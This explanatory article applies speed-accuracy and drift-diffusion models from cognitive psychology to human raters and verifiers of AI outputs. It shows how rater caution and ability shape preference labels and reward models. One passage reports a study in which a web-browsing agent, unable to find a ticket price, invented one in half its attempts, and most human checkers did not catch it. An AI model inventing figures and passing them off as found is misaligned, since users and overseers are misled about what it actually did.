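# Speed–accuracy trade-off models from cognitive psychology applied to people who rate and check AI outputs

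## Choosing between AI answers and deciding when to stop reading

Companies that train AI language models rely on people to judge their output. A rater picks the better of two answers or scores a single answer. A verifier checks one output for faults and accepts or rejects it. Both have to decide on every item when they have read enough, and people who stop earlier get through more items but usually make more mistakes. Psychologists call this the speed–accuracy trade-off. They have measured it since the early twentieth century and modeled it mathematically since about 1960. Most of the experiments behind those models use very simple choices that take about a second, such as which of two lines is longer.

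### A comparison and a check

In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) gave raters a source document, a deliberately difficult question about it, and two long answers from a small version of Llama, Meta's language model. The documents were news stories, Wikipedia pages, Yelp reviews and AI research papers. Raters took 419 seconds, about seven minutes, to work out what a good answer would contain, read both answers and choose one. Marking the passages they liked and disliked added only 36 seconds, probably because choosing an answer already required close reading. On the 100 items that all four raters judged, their agreement was moderate, at 0.47 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

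*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a verifier's task. Twelve employees of a technology firm worked with an agent, a program that browses the web and carries out tasks by itself. One task was to find how much a family with children aged five and two would save on four visits to the Seattle Aquarium by buying annual passes instead of day tickets. In six of the twelve attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and made one up. Participants could read the log of its steps and the screenshots, but only three noticed the guess, and none of them reached the right figure. Another participant saw that the agent was not on the aquarium's official website and remarked that this defeated the point, but decided to trust it anyway and stopped reading, although there was more to check.

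In a follow-up study, the same researchers showed people finished answers and asked whether each was correct. People recognised 83 to 100% of the correct answers as correct, but only 39 to 65% of the wrong ones as wrong, depending on how the screen summarised the agent's work. They spent between five and ten minutes on each answer, thinking aloud. The study had twelve participants and used different questions for each layout, so the exact percentages mean little, but the gap in accuracy between correct and wrong answers is wide.

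Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had 475 people check single sentences from Google's Gemini, using the web for research. They checked 25.2 sentences an hour, which works out to about 143 seconds each, and agreed with the reference verdict 75.1% of the time.

### What becomes of a rater's choice

The recorded choice between two answers is a preference label. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes how developers use many such labels to train a reward model, which is a language model altered to output a single score for any answer to a given prompt. They then train the main model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model stands in for the raters from then on, and it cannot learn from their labels anything they systematically missed.

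Scores and choices meet in the Bradley–Terry model. If answer A has score $r_A$ and answer B has score $r_B$, the probability that a rater prefers A is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. It is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when they differ by 1, and 88% when they differ by 2 (calculated from the formula). Training works in reverse, estimating scores from choices. For each pair, the developer computes a penalty, $-\log P(\text{chosen over rejected})$, and adjusts the reward model to lower the average penalty. If the model already scores A above B by 2, a label favouring A gives a penalty of 0.13 and a label favouring B gives a penalty of 2.13, so the unexpected label changes the scores much more.

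The formula does not include time, so a label that a rater gave after twenty seconds counts as much as one that took seven minutes. If raters tossed a coin on every fifth pair, an 88% preference would show up in the data as 80%, and the fitted difference in scores would shrink from 2 to about 1.4 (again a calculation, which assumes that the other labels follow the formula). Labels that lean the same way whenever raters hurry, for instance towards the answer with the more confident opening, would do more harm than these random ones, because more data would not average them out.

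Raters often report how strongly they prefer an answer, commonly on a five-point scale from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better". Lambert notes that developers usually reduce these ratings to chosen and rejected before training. Meta used the strength of preference in training Llama 2 but dropped it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs again after three days and preferred the same answer in only 68% of 75 comparisons. The researchers found the "slightly better" judgments so inconsistent that they left them out when testing models. These changes of mind need not come from reading too little the first time. They do mean that accuracy is harder to define for a rater than for someone judging the length of a line, because for many pairs no outside standard settles which answer is better. *Deep Reinforcement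 Learning* (2026) gives the same caution about preference data in general and names time pressure as one of the conditions that shape the data.

### Who or what ends the judgment

Forstmann, Ratcliff and Wagenmakers (2016) point out in *Sequential Sampling Models in Cognitive Neuroscience* that an everyday decision consists of two decisions, first to stop deliberating and then which option to choose. *Time-varying decision boundaries* calls these the stopping problem and the decision problem. Instructions to raters tend to focus on the choice and let raters decide when to stop.

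The raters and fact-checkers described above worked at their own pace, and each decided when to stop, which makes their results hard to interpret. Heitz (2014), in *The speed-accuracy tradeoff*, warns that when people choose when to answer, their average time and accuracy show only one of the results they could have produced. With the same skill, the same person could have answered almost at once and done no better than chance, or answered slowly and come close to their best. Telling people to be both quick and accurate does not help, and Heitz quotes the psychologist Ward Edwards, who joked that a computer would reject such an instruction as insoluble.

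A time limit can also determine when someone stops reading. Experimenters sometimes set deadlines, which people know in advance and can prepare for by settling for less evidence. A labelling platform that allowed three minutes per pair would impose a deadline of this kind. Experimenters also use response signals, which arrive at unpredictable times and require an immediate answer. Because people can't prepare for a particular signal time, they approach every item in the same way, and the experimenter sees how much they had worked out when the signal arrived. *The BCD of response time analysis in experimental economics* explains that a person free to continue stops when the evidence for one option is strong enough, while a person cut off by a time limit picks whichever option is ahead at that moment, however narrowly.

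A display of moving dots can keep supplying evidence until the person answers, but an AI answer ends, and a rater may reach the end still undecided. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), experts had to read three long research reports one by one before ranking them, which took 45 to 50 minutes for each set of three. A rater who has finished reading can still gather evidence by rereading, comparing two paragraphs side by side, or looking up a claim. Forstmann and colleagues describe a similar case, a chess player who can see the whole position but still has to extract what matters from it piece by piece. But there is little reason to expect a minute spent going back over old material to yield as much as a minute of first reading did.

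### Evidence that adds up

Suppose a rater is comparing two answers about a tax rule. Answer A opens clearly, which counts slightly in its favour, but then cites the wrong year, which counts against it. Answer B is clumsy but gets the year right. The rater keeps something like a running balance of this evidence, and stops and chooses when it leans far enough to one side. Theories in which a person gathers noisy evidence until a stopping rule is met are called sequential-sampling models. The amount of net evidence at which the person stops is the threshold. A low threshold leads to quick answers but means an early run of misleading impressions can decide the choice, while a high threshold allows time for those impressions to cancel out.

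The idea came from statistics and war work. Alan Turing used sequential analysis to help break the German Enigma code, and at about the same time Abraham Wald developed a general procedure, published in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). In Wald's procedure, an inspector deciding whether to accept or reject a batch of goods tests items one at a time, rather than testing a fixed number. After each test, the inspector works out how much more probable the results so far would be if the batch were bad than if it were good, and stops when that ratio passes an upper or lower limit. In a companion paper, *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action* (1945), Wald stressed that the investigator can choose both the risk of wrongly accepting and the risk of wrongly rejecting. For any given accuracy, no other procedure reaches a decision in less time on average.

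In 1958, Becker had participants turn over cards printed with P or Q and say, whenever they felt ready, whether the deck held two Ps for every Q or equal numbers of each. Each P multiplies the odds in favour of the first deck by 4/3, and each Q multiplies them by 2/3. Starting from even odds, eight Ps in a row therefore bring them to about 10 to 1, and a single Q then lowers them to less than 7 to 1. Heitz reports that people's behaviour fitted Wald's predictions to a first approximation. The experiment is closer to a rater's situation than most later work, because participants took in discrete pieces of meaningful evidence and chose how many to see.

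In 1960 Mervyn Stone used the procedure to model how people make quick choices. In his random walk model, a person samples perceptual information, updates the odds with each sample, and responds when the odds cross a limit. Donald Laming extended the model in 1968. In a simpler rival, the fast-guess model, people either guess at once or do the task properly, and they speed up only by guessing more often. This was roughly right for very easy discriminations. But when Richard Swensson gave people a harder one and removed the likely guesses from the data, accuracy still varied with response time. In 1973 Adam Reed prevented fast guesses by making people wait for a signal before responding, and found the same. People were using the extra time to gather evidence, at least in tasks where there was more to gather. Both models can still be true of one dataset, because a rater may guess on some pairs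 without reading them and weigh the evidence on others.

The version that most researchers now use goes back to Roger Ratcliff's 1978 model of memory retrieval. In this drift-diffusion model, the evidence moves continuously and randomly but trends towards one answer at a steady average speed, called the drift rate. Psychologists have since extended sequential sampling from perception and memory to choices between things people want, work that *Sequential sampling model for multiattribute choice alternatives with random attention time* surveys. Researchers have also applied it to preference labels. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) points out that the drift-diffusion model reduces to the Bradley–Terry formula if one ignores how long the rater took.

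### Why a slow answer is ambiguous

A rater may spend six minutes on a pair of answers instead of the usual three for several reasons. The two answers may be almost equally good, so the evidence keeps cancelling out and the drift rate is low. The drift rate may also be low because the rater knows little about the subject and gets less out of each paragraph. The rater may have a high threshold because they want to be sure. Or they may have a long non-decision time, which is the time spent taking in the item and recording the answer. Response time alone can't distinguish these causes, but accuracy helps, because slow raters are more often right if they are being cautious and more often wrong if they don't know the subject.

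Older adults respond more slowly in many laboratory tasks. Ratcliff, Smith and colleagues (2016), in *Diffusion Decision Model*, report that in many of these tasks the drift rate does not fall with age. Older people are slower because they require more evidence before they answer and have longer non-decision times. Their slowness is easily mistaken for a sign that their minds work less well.

Differences in pace between people who judge AI text are at least as large. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), annotators read pairs of stories of about 500 words each and scored them on six qualities. On the same 60 pairs, one annotator's median time per pair was 108 seconds and another's was 418. The researchers attribute the fastest pace to professional training in rapid reading, which may be correct. But reading 1,000 words in 108 seconds works out to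 over 550 words a minute, even with no time left for scoring, and a low decision threshold would produce the same time.

A slower method does not always give a better judgment. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), people who compared two outputs took a median of 1.92 minutes, against 4.73 for people who filled in a scoring rubric, and recovered the intended order of quality far better. The speed–accuracy trade-off holds when one person does the same task with a stricter or looser standard, but changing the task also changes the drift rate.

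Ratcliff and colleagues limit their model to choices made within a second or two and exclude decisions that involve prolonged deliberation, such as which car to buy. Comparing two AI answers for seven minutes seems more like choosing a car, so it is unclear which of the models' predictions about fast perceptual choices also hold for long reading. Some predictions depend only on the assumption that evidence builds up and that people stop at a level they have chosen, while others require the drift rate to stay constant throughout. An answer whose one serious mistake is in the ninth paragraph does not supply evidence at a constant rate.

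## The drift-diffusion model and its link to preference labels

The drift-diffusion model turns the rater's running balance of evidence into an equation. Let $X$ be the net evidence so far, positive when it favours answer A and negative when it favours answer B. It starts at 0, and over each very short stretch of time $dt$ it changes by

$$dX = v\,dt + s\,dW$$

The first term is the steady trend, and $v$ is the drift rate. The second term is noise, where $dW$ is a random step with mean zero and variance $dt$, and $s$ scales these steps. The person chooses A as soon as $X$ reaches $+b$ or B as soon as it reaches $-b$, where $b$ is the threshold.

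If nothing stopped the process, $X$ would average $vt$ after time $t$, with a standard deviation of $s\sqrt{t}$. When $v$ and $s$ both equal 1, the average and standard deviation are both 1 after one unit of time. After nine units, the average is 9 but the standard deviation is only 3. Waiting improves accuracy because the average grows faster than the standard deviation.

Doubling $v$, $b$ and $s$ together changes only the units of evidence, so every choice and response time stays the same. Researchers therefore fix one of the three by convention, often by setting $s = 1$.

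The response time also includes non-decision time, which the equation leaves out. *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making* (Bogacz, Brown and colleagues) estimated it at 0.37 seconds for one person judging moving dots. Researchers often treat it as a constant when people judge pictures, but *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) notes that it may depend on the text when people judge language. That would make it harder to subtract from raters' response times.

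### Errors and decision time

Suppose that A is the better answer, so that $v$ is positive and an error means reaching $-b$ first. With $s = 1$, the probability of an error and the mean decision time are

$$P(\text{error}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{2vb}} \qquad\qquad \text{mean time} = \frac{b}{v}\tanh(vb)$$

The error probability depends only on the product of drift rate and threshold. Once that product is fairly large, each unit increase divides the error probability by about 7.4. In the second formula, $b/v$ is the time the evidence would take to reach the threshold without noise. The factor $\tanh(vb)$ lies between 0 and 1 and shortens that time, because noise sometimes carries the evidence to a threshold early, and not always to the correct one. If the rater finds no difference between the answers, $v$ is 0, the rater is equally likely to choose either answer, and the mean time is $b^2$. The rater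 still reaches a decision because noise alone eventually carries the evidence to a threshold.

Three cases, calculated from the formulas, show how the two quantities work:

| Case | $v$ | $b$ | Errors | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1 | 1 | 11.9% | 0.76 |
| More caution | 1 | 2 | 1.8% | 1.93 |
| More difficulty | 0.5 | 1 | 26.9% | 0.92 |

The unit of time is arbitrary. If it stood for five minutes, the three decisions would take 3.8, 9.6 and 4.6 minutes on average.

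You can check the average time in the starting case by hand. The person finishes at +1 in 88.1% of decisions and at −1 in 11.9%, so the average finishing point is 0.76. Evidence moves at an average speed of 1, so the average decision takes 0.76 units of time.

Both of the other cases are slower than the starting case, but for different reasons. Doubling the threshold, which represents more caution, makes the decision take two and a half times as long and removes about 85% of the errors. Halving the drift rate, which represents a harder decision, adds only about a fifth to the time but more than doubles the errors. A rater with half the drift rate can get back to 11.9% errors by doubling the threshold, but the mean time then rises to 3.05, four times that of the starting case.

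Caution also has diminishing returns. Raising the threshold from 1 to 2 adds 1.17 units of time and prevents about ten errors per hundred decisions. Raising it from 2 to 3 adds another 1.06 units but prevents fewer than two errors per hundred.

Bogacz and colleagues simulated the starting case 100,000 times. In single runs, the accumulated evidence moved back and forth before reaching a threshold, sometimes the wrong one. The model's decision times are mostly short, with a long tail of slow ones, and human response times have the same shape. But for a given drift rate and threshold, the basic model predicts that wrong answers take exactly as long as right ones, whereas in experiments they are often faster or slower. An extended version allows for this by letting the drift rate and starting point vary from item to item.

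### Wald's test and what it optimises

The model is a continuous form of Wald's test, as Becker's card task illustrates. Each card in that task multiplied the odds by a fixed factor. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so a P adds 0.29 and a Q subtracts 0.41. A person who wants odds of 10 to 1 either way stops when the sum reaches about 2.3 or −2.3. The sum follows a random walk between these two limits, and the walk becomes the diffusion above as the pieces of evidence get smaller and more frequent.

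The net evidence $X$ is then proportional to the logarithm of the odds. If both answers were equally likely to be better at the start, the odds at the threshold are $e^{2vb}$ to 1, however long the person took to reach it. The error formula follows from these odds. In the starting case they are 7.4 to 1, so the person is right 88.1% of the time.

In *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, Wald and Wolfowitz (1948) proved the conjecture that Wald's test is the quickest of its kind. No procedure that is as unlikely or less likely to reject each hypothesis when it is true needs fewer observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true. The same holds in the diffusion model for the rule of stopping at a fixed $+b$ or $-b$. Bogacz and colleagues add that this kind of rule also achieves the best possible reward rate if the person chooses the right threshold. A person who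 sets the threshold too high wastes time.

The proof depends on conditions that are easy to arrange with dots or cards. There are two hypotheses, and the person knows how the evidence would behave under each. In the model, this means the person knows the size of the drift rate but not its sign. The quality of the evidence stays constant, and each new piece is independent of the earlier ones.

Raters rarely work under these conditions. Some pairs of answers are close and others are not, and the rater doesn't know in advance which are which. The odds implied by the same net evidence therefore vary from pair to pair. With $X = 1$, they are 7.4 to 1 if the drift rate is 1, but about 1.6 to 1 if it is 0.25 (calculated from the same formula). A rater who is still undecided after a long time has reason to suspect a close pair, and a threshold that falls over time may then do better than a fixed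 one. Independence is also doubtful, because a rater who misreads a paragraph may well misread it the same way again. So the theorem gives a standard for an idealised task, and a rater who departs from the fixed-threshold rule isn't necessarily making a mistake.

### Rival models of accumulation

In the drift-diffusion model, evidence for A is also evidence against B. Race models drop this assumption and keep a separate running total for each answer. The person chooses the answer whose total reaches a threshold first. Bogacz and colleagues compared six models and found that, with suitable settings, they could reduce all but the race model to drift-diffusion. The race model is also slower at the same accuracy, because the person stops when one total is high rather than when it is far enough ahead of the other.

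The two models make different predictions about pairs of similarly good answers. Suppose a rater compares two excellent answers, then two poor ones, with the same small gap in quality in each pair. If the decision depends only on that gap, both pairs should take equally long. In a race model, the rater should decide faster on the excellent pair if better answers build up their totals faster. Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025) work out one version, the log-normal race, in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*. In that model, doubling both speeds halves the mean time and leaves the choice probabilities unchanged.

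Usher and McClelland's leaky competing accumulator (2001) also has a separate total for each answer, but each total leaks away over time and suppresses the other as it grows. If leakage is stronger than suppression, recent evidence counts for more, as it would for a rater who has half forgotten the first answer by the end of the second. If suppression is stronger, early evidence counts for more, so an answer that opens well is hard to overtake. Bogacz and colleagues show that a simplified version of the model behaves almost exactly like drift-diffusion when leakage and suppression are equal and both are strong.

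Brown and Heathcote's linear ballistic accumulator (2008) is a race model without moment-to-moment noise. As Echenique and colleagues describe it, each answer's total starts at a random point and rises at a random but constant speed until the decision. Errors occur when the worse answer starts far enough ahead or rises faster. A higher threshold reduces the effect of a head start but can't correct for the worse answer rising faster, so caution has a more limited benefit than in drift-diffusion, where waiting averages out the noise. Both kinds of race extend easily to more than two answers, which would suit raters who rank several at once.

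Echenique and colleagues compared drift-diffusion with the log-normal race using data from people who chose between a smaller sum of money today and a larger sum later. They fitted each model to 100 choices per person and used it to predict 40 others. Drift-diffusion mispredicted about 6% of them and was more accurate than the race model, even when the researchers fitted drift-diffusion without response times. This is good evidence that drift-diffusion works for choices between two sums and two dates, but much weaker evidence that it works for raters, who have to read several hundred words before they can compare anything.

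### From diffusion to Bradley–Terry

In a preference task, the drift rate represents how much better the rater finds answer A than answer B, and it is negative if the rater prefers B. An "error" means choosing the answer that the rater would like less on balance.

The probability of choosing A is the probability of reaching $+b$ first:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2vb}}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with $r_A - r_B = 2vb$. The starting case above corresponds to a score difference of 2 and an 88% preference, the cautious case to a difference of 4, and the difficult case to a difference of 1. Sawarni and colleagues point out that the match is exact if we ignore response times. This holds only for the basic model, with one drift rate and one threshold for each comparison.

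The derivation gives the Bradley–Terry formula a psychological interpretation, but a good fit to preference labels doesn't show that raters accumulate evidence this way. Economists use the same formula, which they call the logit model, without modeling how a decision unfolds over time.

The score difference that a developer estimates from labels therefore depends on the product of drift rate and threshold. A score difference of 2 may come from a rater with a clear preference and a low threshold ($v = 1$, $b = 1$) or from one with a preference half as strong and a threshold twice as high ($v = 0.5$, $b = 2$). Both choose A 88% of the time, and *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* explains that no number of choices can distinguish them. Their mean decision times, 0.76 and 3.05, differ by a factor of four, which is why researchers have started to build estimators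 that also use response times. The drift rate itself depends on both the strength of the rater's preference and how well the rater understands the subject.

### Pooling raters of different caution

If every rater has the same threshold, the problem is mild, because the threshold scales all the scores by the same factor and keeps the answers in the same order. It acts like the temperature in a machine-learning model, which makes choices more or less random without changing which option is ahead. But a change in caution can still look like a change in quality. If a company told its raters to hurry and their thresholds fell from 2 to 1, every fitted score difference would halve, even though the answers were no closer in quality.

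Sawarni and colleagues describe a threshold that depends on both the task and the person. If raters are careful with medical questions and quick with jokes, the same preference strength produces a larger score difference for medical questions. A reward model trained on both would treat the medical preferences as stronger.

Differences between raters cause other distortions. If two raters agree about everything but have thresholds of 1 and 2, and each supplies half the labels, the pooled labels give a score difference of 2.61 for a pair of answers with a drift rate of 1, and 0.74 for a pair with a drift rate of 0.25. The better answer still wins most of the time in both pairs, but a preference that is four times as strong looks only about three and a half times as strong.

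When raters disagree, their pooled labels can favour the output they like less on average. Suppose a hurried rater clearly prefers A ($v = 1$, $b = 0.5$) and a careful rater mildly prefers B ($v = -0.6$, $b = 2$). The hurried rater chooses A 73% of the time, and the careful rater chooses B 92% of the time. With equal numbers of labels from each, A wins only 41% of the comparisons, although the average preference favours A. The careful rater's preference counts for more because that rater chooses more consistently.

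Differences in pace can have the opposite effect. The hurried rater takes 0.23 units of time per decision and the careful rater takes 2.78. If non-decision time were negligible and both worked the same hours on similar pairs, the hurried rater would supply about twelve times as many labels as the careful rater, and A would win 68% of the pooled comparisons. The pooled result would then depend on how the company allocated the work as well as on the raters' opinions of the answers.

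Methods that add response times can run into the same difficulty. Sawarni and colleagues set the threshold to 1 in their main analysis and assume that all raters share the same preferences, given the recorded features of each comparison. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* allows preferences to differ but assumes a common threshold. If thresholds vary, its estimate approaches the lowest one in the pool as the amount of data grows. The estimate is still roughly right when the thresholds are close together. When caution varies with something the company records, such as the type of task or the annotation interface, the researchers suggest estimating a separate threshold for each group.

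## Separating a rater's ability from a rater's caution

Two hypothetical raters judge pairs of answers for which the company already knows the better one, and both are right 88.1% of the time. The first has a drift rate of 1 and a threshold of 1. The second has a drift rate of 0.5 and a threshold of 2. Their accuracy is the same because it depends only on the product of drift rate and threshold. The company would want to treat them differently because the first could avoid most of their errors by reading for longer, while the second is already cautious and would probably gain more from training in the subject.

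The first rater takes an average of 0.76 units of time per decision and the second takes 3.05, but accuracy and average time aren't enough to separate ability from caution. A third rater could have the same drift rate and threshold as the first, but spend another 2.28 units on every item opening documents and filling in a form. That rater would also be right 88.1% of the time and take 3.05 units on average, like the second rater, but with less variable times. A fixed delay lengthens every response equally, so the third rater's times have a standard deviation of 0.58, like the first rater's, compared with 2.34 for the second rater's (all calculated from the model).

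### Calculating the three quantities

EZ-diffusion is a method for working out drift rate, threshold and non-decision time from a person's accuracy and the mean and variance of their response times. Wagenmakers and colleagues devised it in 2007 because the drift-diffusion model was hard to fit, as Dutilh, Annis and colleagues (2018) recount in *The Quality of Response Time Data Inference*. Let $P$ be the proportion of correct answers, $M$ the mean response time, $V$ the variance, and $L = \ln\frac{P}{1-P}$ the logarithm of the odds of being right. For a person who does better than chance,

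$$v = s\left[\frac{L\,(P^2L - PL + P - \tfrac{1}{2})}{V}\right]^{1/4} \qquad\qquad 2b = \frac{s^2L}{v}$$

$$\text{non-decision time} = M - \frac{b}{v}(2P-1)$$

The second formula gives the distance between the two thresholds, $2b$. The last term of the third formula is the mean decision time from the drift-diffusion model, with the $\tanh$ factor rewritten as $2P-1$.

For example, a person might be right 80.2% of the time, with a mean response time of 0.723 seconds and a variance of 0.112. Researchers who use this method usually set the noise $s$ to 0.1. $L$ is 1.40, and the fraction in square brackets is almost exactly 1, so the drift rate is 0.10. The distance between the thresholds is 0.01 × 1.40 / 0.10, or 0.14. The mean decision time is 0.42 seconds, which leaves 0.30 seconds of non-decision time. If $s$ were 1, the same person would have a drift rate of 1.0 and a threshold $b$ of 0.7.

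The formulas also distinguish the raters described above. At equal accuracy, the estimated drift rate depends only on the variance and is inversely proportional to its fourth root. The second rater's variance is 16 times the first's, so the second rater's drift rate is half as high. The third rater has the same variance as the first and therefore the same drift rate.

EZ-diffusion calculates three parameters from three statistics, so it always fits perfectly, even for someone who never weighed any evidence. Researchers therefore have to check the model's assumptions separately. Response times should have a long tail of slow responses, and the tail should grow as items get harder. Errors should take about as long as correct answers. The person should start midway between the thresholds. A verifier who expects most AI outputs to be right may start closer to "accept". That could be one reason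 the people studied by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues recognised most correct answers but missed many wrong ones. An extended version, EZ2, can also estimate the starting point.

Some researchers combine speed and accuracy in a single score instead of estimating these quantities. The inverse efficiency score divides mean response time by the proportion correct, so a lower score is better. A rater with a drift rate and threshold of 1 scores 0.86. If the same rater raises the threshold to 2, the score becomes 1.96, which makes them look less than half as efficient although their ability hasn't changed (again calculated from the model). Ranking raters by correct labels per hour would penalize caution in the same way.

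Vandierendonck (2021), in *On the Utility of Integrated Speed-Accuracy Measures*, simulated five scores that combine speed and accuracy, and found that all of them changed with caution when the drift-diffusion model generated the data. The scores still reliably detected differences between experimental conditions when the conditions came in random order, because each level of caution then affected all the conditions alike. Random ordering doesn't help when comparing raters, because each rater brings their own level of caution to every item.

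### Full and hierarchical fitting

EZ-diffusion discards most of the information in a set of response times. The full drift-diffusion model lets the drift rate, starting point and non-decision time vary from item to item. Researchers fit it to the whole distribution of times, separately for correct answers and errors, and errors are usually in short supply. A common rule of thumb is to have about ten errors in each condition. A person who is wrong 5% of the time needs about 200 judgments per condition to make ten errors, and one who is wrong 11.9% of the time needs about 84.

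EZ-diffusion can work with fewer judgments, but the estimates are rough. For a rater with a drift rate and threshold of 1, by an approximate calculation, the standard error of the estimated drift rate is 18% after 50 judgments and 8% after 250, and that of the estimated threshold is 12% and 5%. Fifty judgments would be enough to distinguish the first two raters, but not to detect a 10% difference in ability. At the seven minutes per pair that CH-Wang and colleagues measured, 50 judgments take about six hours and 250 take about 29.

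Hierarchical fitting gets more out of small samples by estimating the group and the individuals at the same time. *Dissociable mechanisms of speed-accuracy tradeoff during visual perceptual learning* (Zhang and Rowe, 2014) describes the method, which treats each person's drift rate, threshold and non-decision time as draws from group distributions. Someone with few judgments gets an estimate close to the group average, while someone with many gets one that depends mostly on their own data. Dutilh and colleagues suggest hierarchical methods for studies in which many people each contribute a small number of trials, as they do in much annotation work.

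How many judgments per person a hierarchical fit needs depends on how many people there are and how much they differ. If raters' drift rates had a standard deviation of 20% around the average, a rater's own data would get slightly more than half the weight in their estimate after 50 judgments, and about 85% after 250 (calculated from the standard errors above). Hierarchical fits work well for describing a workforce, but they are less suitable for deciding whether to dismiss someone after 50 judgments, because they pull the estimates for unusually good or bad raters toward the average.

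### Slow older adults and error-prone patients

Separating these quantities can show why one group responds more slowly than another. In 2001 Ratcliff, Thapar and McKoon asked younger and older adults to decide whether a screen of asterisks came from a high-number or a low-number set. The older participants were slower but slightly more accurate. Their drift rate was about the same as the younger participants' or a little higher, but they had wider thresholds and took about 50 milliseconds longer over the non-decision part of the task.

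Ratcliff and McKoon (2008) list ageing among the practical areas where researchers have used sequential-sampling models to reinterpret well-known findings. The new interpretation of ageing doesn't seem to depend on one model. Dutilh and colleagues report that researchers who reanalysed a study of ageing and recognition memory with the linear ballistic accumulator reached the same conclusion as with the drift-diffusion model.

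The same analysis can also reveal a problem with ability that looks like a lack of caution. Metin and colleagues (2013) fitted the drift-diffusion model to data from people with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, which is often associated with impulsiveness, and concluded that their performance reflected inefficient processing rather than impulsiveness. Telling them to slow down would miss the main problem, as it would for a rater whose errors come from not understanding the material.

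These findings come from tasks that take about a second. They show that the method can overturn the intuitive interpretation of response times. They don't show that older raters, or slow raters in general, are more careful with AI answers.

### Instructions that change more than caution

If the threshold measures caution, telling people to hurry should lower it without changing the drift rate or non-decision time. Psychologists call this selective influence. Heitz notes that many models explain the speed–accuracy trade-off by a change in threshold alone, but that researchers now challenge this account.

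The early tests gave mixed results. In 2004 Voss, Rothermund and Voss had people judge whether squares contained more green or orange pixels, and varied the difficulty, the instructions, the frequency of each colour and the ease of pressing the button. Each change affected the quantity it was supposed to affect, but instructions to be careful also increased the estimated non-decision time. In a 2015 study of recognition memory by Arnold, Bröder and Bayen, instructions to be careful changed all three quantities in the full model but only the intended one in EZ-diffusion.

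Zhang and Rowe found that the effect of emphasising accuracy depends on practice. Six adults judged whether moving dots drifted left or right, in six sessions of 672 trials each. Some blocks emphasised speed and others accuracy. In the first session, emphasising accuracy raised the threshold, the non-decision time and, less clearly, the drift rate. By the end of training, it raised only the threshold. If raters responded in the same way, asking them to be careful would make newcomers read both longer and better, but would only make experienced raters read longer. The study was small and used a different task, so this is only a hypothesis about raters.

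Heitz and Schall trained two monkeys to make perceptual choices quickly or carefully, depending on a coloured cue, and recorded neurons involved in the decision. When they fitted a model to the choices and response times alone, they got the usual result, a lower threshold under speed cues. The neural recordings pointed instead to faster accumulation of evidence (a higher drift rate) and a threshold about 20% higher. Cassey, Heathcote and Brown (2014), in *Brain and Behavior in Decision-Making*, built both neural findings into a linear ballistic accumulator and found that it fitted the monkeys' behaviour well. Two incompatible accounts could therefore explain much the same behaviour, and a company with only its raters' labels and response times would have no reason to doubt the usual one.

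Dutilh and colleagues tested how much the conclusions depend on the analyst. They had twenty students judge the direction of moving dots on easy and hard trials, in blocks that emphasised speed or accuracy. On hard trials, emphasising speed cut the mean response time from 0.75 to 0.52 seconds and accuracy from 86% to 75%. In some blocks, one direction was twice as common as the other.

From these results, the researchers made 14 data sets, each comparing two conditions. Seventeen teams of experts analysed them without knowing what differed between the conditions. For each data set, every team judged whether the conditions differed in ease, caution, bias or non-decision time. No two teams used the same procedure. On average, 71% of their conclusions matched what the experimenters had changed. The most accurate team used EZ2, one of the simplest methods, and got 84% right. Teams using the full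 drift-diffusion model averaged 73%, about the same as those using simpler versions.

Many of the mistakes depended on which model a team used. When only the instructions differed, teams using the drift-diffusion model tended to find a difference in non-decision time as well as in caution, while teams using the linear ballistic accumulator tended to find a difference in ease.

Some of these may not have been mistakes. People who are told to be accurate may try harder and get better evidence, or they may check which button they are about to press. Dutilh and colleagues therefore scored the answers again under other assumptions. When they assumed that the instructions also changed non-decision time, the average score for simple drift-diffusion rose from 74% to 83%, while the average for the linear ballistic accumulator fell from 66% to 56%. When they assumed that the instructions changed ease,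 leaving out three data sets where this was hard to score, the average for the accumulator rose to 76%. The right answer depends on how the instructions affected the students, which their choices and response times don't show.

For a rating project, the safest conclusions are those that hold under more than one model. If a drift-diffusion model and a race model both explain a rater's slowness by a high threshold, caution is a reasonable explanation. If one explains it by caution and the other by low ability, the company should look at the rater's work before deciding what to do.

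### What a rating project would have to collect

The formulas use how often a rater is right, which a company can measure with items whose correct answers it already knows. It can give verifiers some outputs with planted faults and others it has checked thoroughly, and give raters pairs in which one answer is clearly wrong. These items have to be hard enough to produce some errors. If they are all very easy, most raters will get every one right, and the formulas will not work because the odds of being right will be infinite.

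Many pairs have no correct answer, but the company can show them twice and check whether the rater makes the same choice. If a rater chooses their usual favourite with probability $p$ each time, independently, the two choices agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people made the same choice again in 68% of comparisons. The formula then gives $p = 0.8$, assuming every pair was equally difficult. Raters who remember their first answer will seem more consistent than they are, so the repeats should be well spaced.

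Consistency measures something slightly different from ability, because the drift rate in a preference task partly reflects the strength of the preference. A rater who finds two jokes equally funny will have a drift rate near zero, however good their judgment of humour. Items with known faults are therefore a better test of ability, while repeated pairs show how reliably a rater expresses their own preferences. For both tests, raters should judge the same items or random selections from the same pool, or differences in item difficulty will look like differences in ability.

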